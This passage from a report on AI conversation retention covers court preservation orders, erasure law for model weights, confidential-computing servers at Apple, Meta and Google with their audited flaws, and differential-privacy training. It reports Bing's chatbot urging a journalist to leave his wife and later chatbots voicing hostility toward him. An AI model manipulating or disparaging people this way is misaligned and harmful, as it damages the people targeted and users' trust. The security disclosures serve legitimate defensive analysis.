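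Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement system that can store the conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitors read a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer. The system entered public beta in November, and Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations or use them for training, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). OpenAI began testing a comparable system in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's system can keep the data on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. Both designs still keep a record of past queries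 but change who can open it.

### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* argued that users' conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers of the developer interface. It included chats that users had deleted and, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, temporary chats. OpenAI normally removes both within 30 days.

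OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach. OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company still held some data from April to September. April is probably included because a chat deleted in the middle of that month was still within its 30-day retention period when the order arrived.

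OpenAI kept this material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It said that the order did not change its training policies, so the AI system learned nothing from the material. But OpenAI now had to keep deleted chats indefinitely instead of for the promised 30 days. In November 2025, the court separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

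The order did not affect customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. OpenAI did store the chats of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, but the court excluded Enterprise from the order at a hearing on 27 May, and OpenAI lists Edu as unaffected too. Enterprise and Edu chats were protected only by the scope of this order, so a later court could require OpenAI to preserve them.

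### Conversations that return through the public web

A conversation can also reach a later model through the public web, without passing through the operator's training pipeline. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index some chats that users had shared, then withdrew the feature after public criticism. They found that Amazon also posted shared chats for indexing, with the user's name removed. Five of the six developers acknowledge training on public web data, and OpenAI confirms in its *EU privacy policy* that it collects such data to develop its models. Once a chat is on a public page, any developer can copy it, including one whose products the user has never used, and opting out with the original provider does not remove those copies.

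Press coverage can have a similar effect. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The story drew worldwide attention, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot soon after. In August 2024, Roose wrote that chatbots from other companies had become oddly hostile to him. When someone asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it produced a long rant that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

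The most likely explanation is that later models had trained on articles about the exchange and associated Roose's name with a threat to chatbots. A reset would not have helped, because the articles were already published. But nobody compared these models with versions trained without the articles, so the evidence is anecdotal. Some chatbots also search the web before answering, so they can find a story that is not in their weights. Roose's case is unusual, since few users' conversations attract enough coverage for a model to see the same name and story many times. A model is much less likely to be able to recall a shared chat that appears on only one page.

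### Personal data in finished weights

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and the United Kingdom kept this right after leaving the EU. Deleting a conversation from a log is straightforward, but regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights do not store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the weights.

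The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in December 2024. In its opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Extraction experiments are therefore legally relevant. A model that outputs real customers' email addresses would have difficulty meeting this standard, but one failed attack would not show that a model is anonymous.

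The board says that regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data concerned or, if that is not possible, to delete the whole dataset or the model. King and colleagues report that by 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission had similarly required three companies to delete algorithms as well as the personal data behind them, but none of the cases involved a large language model developer.

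The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also accepts that a model can contain personal data. According to its guidance on AI, some simpler kinds of model store training examples by design, and an attacker may be able to infer training data from other kinds. When a model contains someone's data by design, granting a request for erasure may mean retraining the model without that data or deleting the model.

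How much work it takes to comply depends on how the operator trains. If each new model starts from a clean base and uses only recent conversations, a deleted chat can drop out at the next retraining. An operator that keeps updating the same weights, as Cursor's posts describe, may have to go back to a version from before the chat and repeat every later update without it. Blocking the person's name in the model's answers would take much less work, but it would leave the weights unchanged.

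## Deployed safeguards: processing without retention and training with noise

Deleting a stored conversation is difficult, especially once a model has trained on it. Some companies have therefore built servers that discard each request immediately after answering it. A few companies also add noise during training, which hides each person's contribution to the finished model.

### How Apple's servers forget

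Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder tasks, such as summarising a long text, to a service called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through four steps:

1. The device asks for a server and receives a short list of available ones. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. A single-use token shows that the device may use the service, without identifying its owner.
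2. The device checks each server's *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which program the server is running. The proof contains a fingerprint of the program's code, and the device looks for the same fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove one without detection.
3. If the fingerprints match, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it. The machines that pass the request along do not have the key.
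4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data. It also changes the key to its storage at every restart, so anything it wrote there by accident becomes unreadable.

Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which engineers normally use to fix faults but which could expose requests. It promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of recording it in a log, so that researchers can look for hidden ways of keeping data.

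Anthropic's and OpenAI's zero data retention contracts for businesses promise a similar result without this proof. Apple argues that outsiders generally cannot check such a promise and that an operator may break it by accident. An engineer investigating a fault could, for example, switch on logging and record thousands of requests. The customer can sue over a breach only after finding out about it. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory they no longer need. This keeps old conversations away from the solver, but users still have to trust that the operator has done it.

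The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that a system like Apple's can leave no trace of a request only if the operator does not train on that request, because training is meant to retain something from the data.

### What outsiders found in Apple's system

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and built a chat program that could send the service any question. The service's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as expected of a stateless service. But a server that secretly stored requests without using them would also pass this test.

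They also found weaknesses in the tokens. Each device uses a long-lived token to obtain batches of single-use ones. A number stored with each single-use token links it to the long-lived one, so a server that has both tokens and the number could tell which requests came from the same device. Leaks from separate requests can compound only if an observer can link those requests. Apple reduces the risk by giving both tokens and the number only to the server that processes the request, and by spreading requests over randomly chosen servers. An intruder in one server would therefore see few of any person's requests.

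Other token checks were weaker than Apple had documented. Dittmar and colleagues used a "single-use" token two to five times before it stopped working. The servers also accepted long-lived tokens with an invalid signature, although Apple's published code checks for this. These faults mainly affect Apple's control over who uses the service, and the researchers did not use them to read anyone's requests.

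A more serious flaw became known in May 2026. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports a researcher's finding that a server could unpack a malicious archive during start-up and put files in the wrong place. One such file made the server send its logs to an outside address. In a test, the logs showed which app had made a request, how long the prompt was and how quickly the model answered. The attestation covered the approved programs but not the writable files that could change their behaviour, so an altered server looked the same as a clean one.

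The researcher used Apple's simulated servers, not live ones, and received a $150,000 reward. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public register, rates it as medium severity (6.5 out of 10) and lists the Apple release that fixed it. An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network.

### Meta's Private Processing and Incognito Chat

Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, so that WhatsApp could summarise encrypted messages without the company reading them. It runs in *enclaves*, areas of a server that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine and from the operator's staff. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how the user's phone checks each enclave's attestation against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. The servers do not keep a prompt cache after a request ends,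 so one user cannot detect another's text by timing the replies.

In May 2026, Meta began using this system for a chatbot mode called Incognito Chat. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta promises that nobody else, including Meta, can read these conversations and that the company does not save them. Quartz (2026) reports that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session. Until then, the phone resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the model can still combine details from the whole conversation.

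Some information also leaves the enclave in readable form. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a web search and sends it to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits the model to five searches per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, which still lets up to 500 characters leave per prompt. A search such as "methotrexate side effects 34-year-old teacher Leeds" uses only about half of the 100 characters. Users can see the searches and can turn the feature off.

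Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. The firm explains four of the most serious in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026):

| Flaw | What it could have allowed | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
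| The server loaded settings after taking the program's fingerprint | An insider could add malicious code without changing the attestation | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The fingerprint left out descriptions of the hardware | A fake device could read messages from the server's memory | A check of these descriptions at start-up |
| The phone believed the server's own account of its security updates | A server with old, vulnerable software could pass as up to date | A check against a certificate signed by the chip maker |
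| Attestations had no proof of freshness | After one break-in, an attacker could reuse an attestation indefinitely | A new attestation for each connection |

Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits still considered it difficult to make the server software rebuildable by outside researchers, who need to rebuild it themselves to confirm that the published version is the real one.

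NCC Group (2025), another security firm, reviewed the system separately, mainly by reading its source code. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, it found unnecessary network connections that a compromised machine could have used to extract data. Both firms concluded that the system's security still depends partly on trust.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute also processes requests in enclaves, but Google, rather than the phone, checks which servers to trust. The phone encrypts each request with a fixed public key. A central Google system examines the server's attestation and, if it passes, authorises the server to have requests decrypted.

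Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 working days on the system in 2025. In their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that it gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data, for instance by authorising an altered server that sends out copies. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model, and those chips have to process the text unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

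The most notable faults the reviewers found were low-risk or hard to exploit. One was that, under certain conditions, an observer might identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their addresses. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying enclave platform. At the time, Google published fingerprints of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later.

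The four arrangements differ in who checks the server:

| Arrangement | Who checks which program the server is running |
|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, against Apple's public log |
| Meta's Private Processing | The user's device, against a log kept by Cloudflare |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's central system |
| Zero-retention contract | Nobody outside the operator |

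### What attestation leaves unproven

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular program, as long as the fingerprint includes everything that can change the program's behaviour. It does not prove that the program deletes requests. Researchers have to establish that by studying the program, which they can do only if the operator publishes it.

The proof also depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys used for attestation. An attacker with such keys could run an AI model with no protection while the attestation still looked valid. The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. But the equipment is cheap, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. An operator has physical access to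 its servers, so users have to trust it, or whoever runs the data centre, not to carry out such an attack.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack, which needs no physical access, that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. An attacker with a key from a broken chip anywhere in the world could once have impersonated Meta's servers. After the audit, Meta began publishing a list of its authorised machines, which makes a key from any other chip much less useful.

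Apple is trying to depend less on any single chip maker. In 2026, it began to run some requests on NVIDIA and Intel hardware in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers for parts that could leak user data, so an attacker would have to defeat them all. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during that summer's test period.

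Even perfect hardware would leave other ways for information about a user to persist. Attestation covers the server, so it cannot show that the user's phone keeps no history. It also cannot stop an answer from returning in a later request, for instance through a calendar that the assistant can edit. The protection also does not extend to requests sent to another company. As Axios points out, Apple's guarantees do not apply when a user chooses to send a question to ChatGPT.

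### Models trained with noise

An operator that deletes every request also gives up the chance to learn from it. Training with differential privacy offers a compromise.

Google uses differential privacy to train language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. Each phone calculates changes to a small language model from its owner's typing and sends only those changes to Google's servers, which combine the changes from thousands of phones and add noise. By early 2024, Google had released more than 30 of these models. The privacy guarantee covers everything one user contributes to a model, with a δ of one in ten billion and an ε between 0.994 and 13.69.

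Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that someone's typing helped to train a model. At the lowest ε, studying the model could raise that to at most about 73%. At the highest, the limit is 99.9999%, so the guarantee alone offers almost no protection. The loss in quality seems acceptable for next-word suggestions, since Google has said that all its future keyboard language models must have such a guarantee.

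Differential privacy reduces the capability of general-purpose models much more. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google judged it roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization in a standard 50-token extraction test.

VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, but this guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. For a single sequence, the observer's certainty could rise from 50% to at most 88%. If one person's writing filled 50 sequences, the combined ε would be 100, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Google trained the model mainly on web pages, code and scientific text, so its results do not show how well the method would work on private conversations.

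No leading chatbot is publicly known to be trained on its users' conversations with differential privacy. VaultGemma suggests one reason, which is that such training could leave a chatbot years behind its competitors and lose the company users. A company could limit the loss of quality by training on public text in the usual way and adding noise only when it fine-tunes on conversations. It would still have to cap how much each person contributes.

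### Counting uses without reading conversations

Developers often want to know only what people use a product for, which they can learn without collecting conversations. Apple does this for Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a written description. It checks whether a particular phrase has appeared on randomly chosen devices whose owners have agreed to share usage data. Each device adds noise to its response, so a single "yes" is only weak evidence that the phrase appeared there.

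For example, suppose that 100,000 devices each answer truthfully three times out of four and falsely otherwise. If nobody has used a phrase, about 25,000 devices will still say yes. If 1,000 people have used it, the expected number rises by 500 to 25,500, well beyond the normal random variation of about 140. If only one person has used it, the expected number rises by half an answer, too little to detect. Apple can therefore discover popular requests but not unusual ones.

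Google has described a system for longer texts in which a language model inside an enclave sorts people's transcripts by topic, and developers see only noisy totals for each topic. Google says in a statement in Anderson and colleagues' report that it has also published the programs behind its private statistics so that others can inspect them. This arrangement keeps developers from learning about individuals. The model in the enclave still reads every transcript, however, so the arrangement keeps that knowledge from later models only if the enclave discards the text.

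These methods suit questions someone has thought of in advance. They are less useful for finding out why an assistant failed in one unusual conversation, which developers often need to know.

### Keeping the history on the user's device

A common objection to systems that don't retain user data is that they cannot adapt to their users. Axios notes that Apple's approach limits how much of a user's history the company can keep for personalisation. An assistant that starts afresh every time will have no record that someone is allergic to penicillin or has already tried restarting the router.

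Deleting requests may also slow a model's improvement, because the operator cannot train on them. In Dittmar and colleagues' tests, Apple's server model did worse than its competitors, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat it by 16.7 to 22.8% on a standard set of exam questions. But the models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of deletion. Apple has since used technology from Gemini to build its newer models, which suggests that a company can improve a private service without training on its users' requests.

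The usual way to make up for lost personalisation is to keep the history on the user's device and send it when needed. Meta already does this within a conversation, and a phone could do the same with notes saved over several years. The operator would then have no stored history that a court could demand or a thief could steal from its servers. The user could delete a note without wondering whether copies remained in the company's logs.

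However, this brings the history back into each query, where the limit of *b* bits does not apply. If the phone attaches a thousand notes to every request, a server that retains nothing has as much information about the user during each episode as one with a permanent memory store. The arrangement protects the user from the operator but does little for Kumar and Garrabrant's aim of keeping the solver ignorant.

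The phone could choose only the notes that a request needs, such as the allergy for a question about antibiotics. This helps, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model could work out a secret from five well-chosen notes. The phone also has to avoid saving the assistant's guesses about the user, which could otherwise build up from session to session even though no server retains them.

History stored on the device also needs protection. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp could record sensitive details of AI requests in logs on the user's phone, a problem it rated low in severity. WhatsApp also offers a report, off by default, that lets users check everything they have sent to Private Processing. Anyone who obtains a saved copy can read the messages in it. Dittmar and colleagues found that software on Apple's devices decides in the background whether to send a request to the cloud. It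 doesn't notify users at the time, and they cannot restrict the AI features to models on the device, so they may not know when part of their history leaves it.
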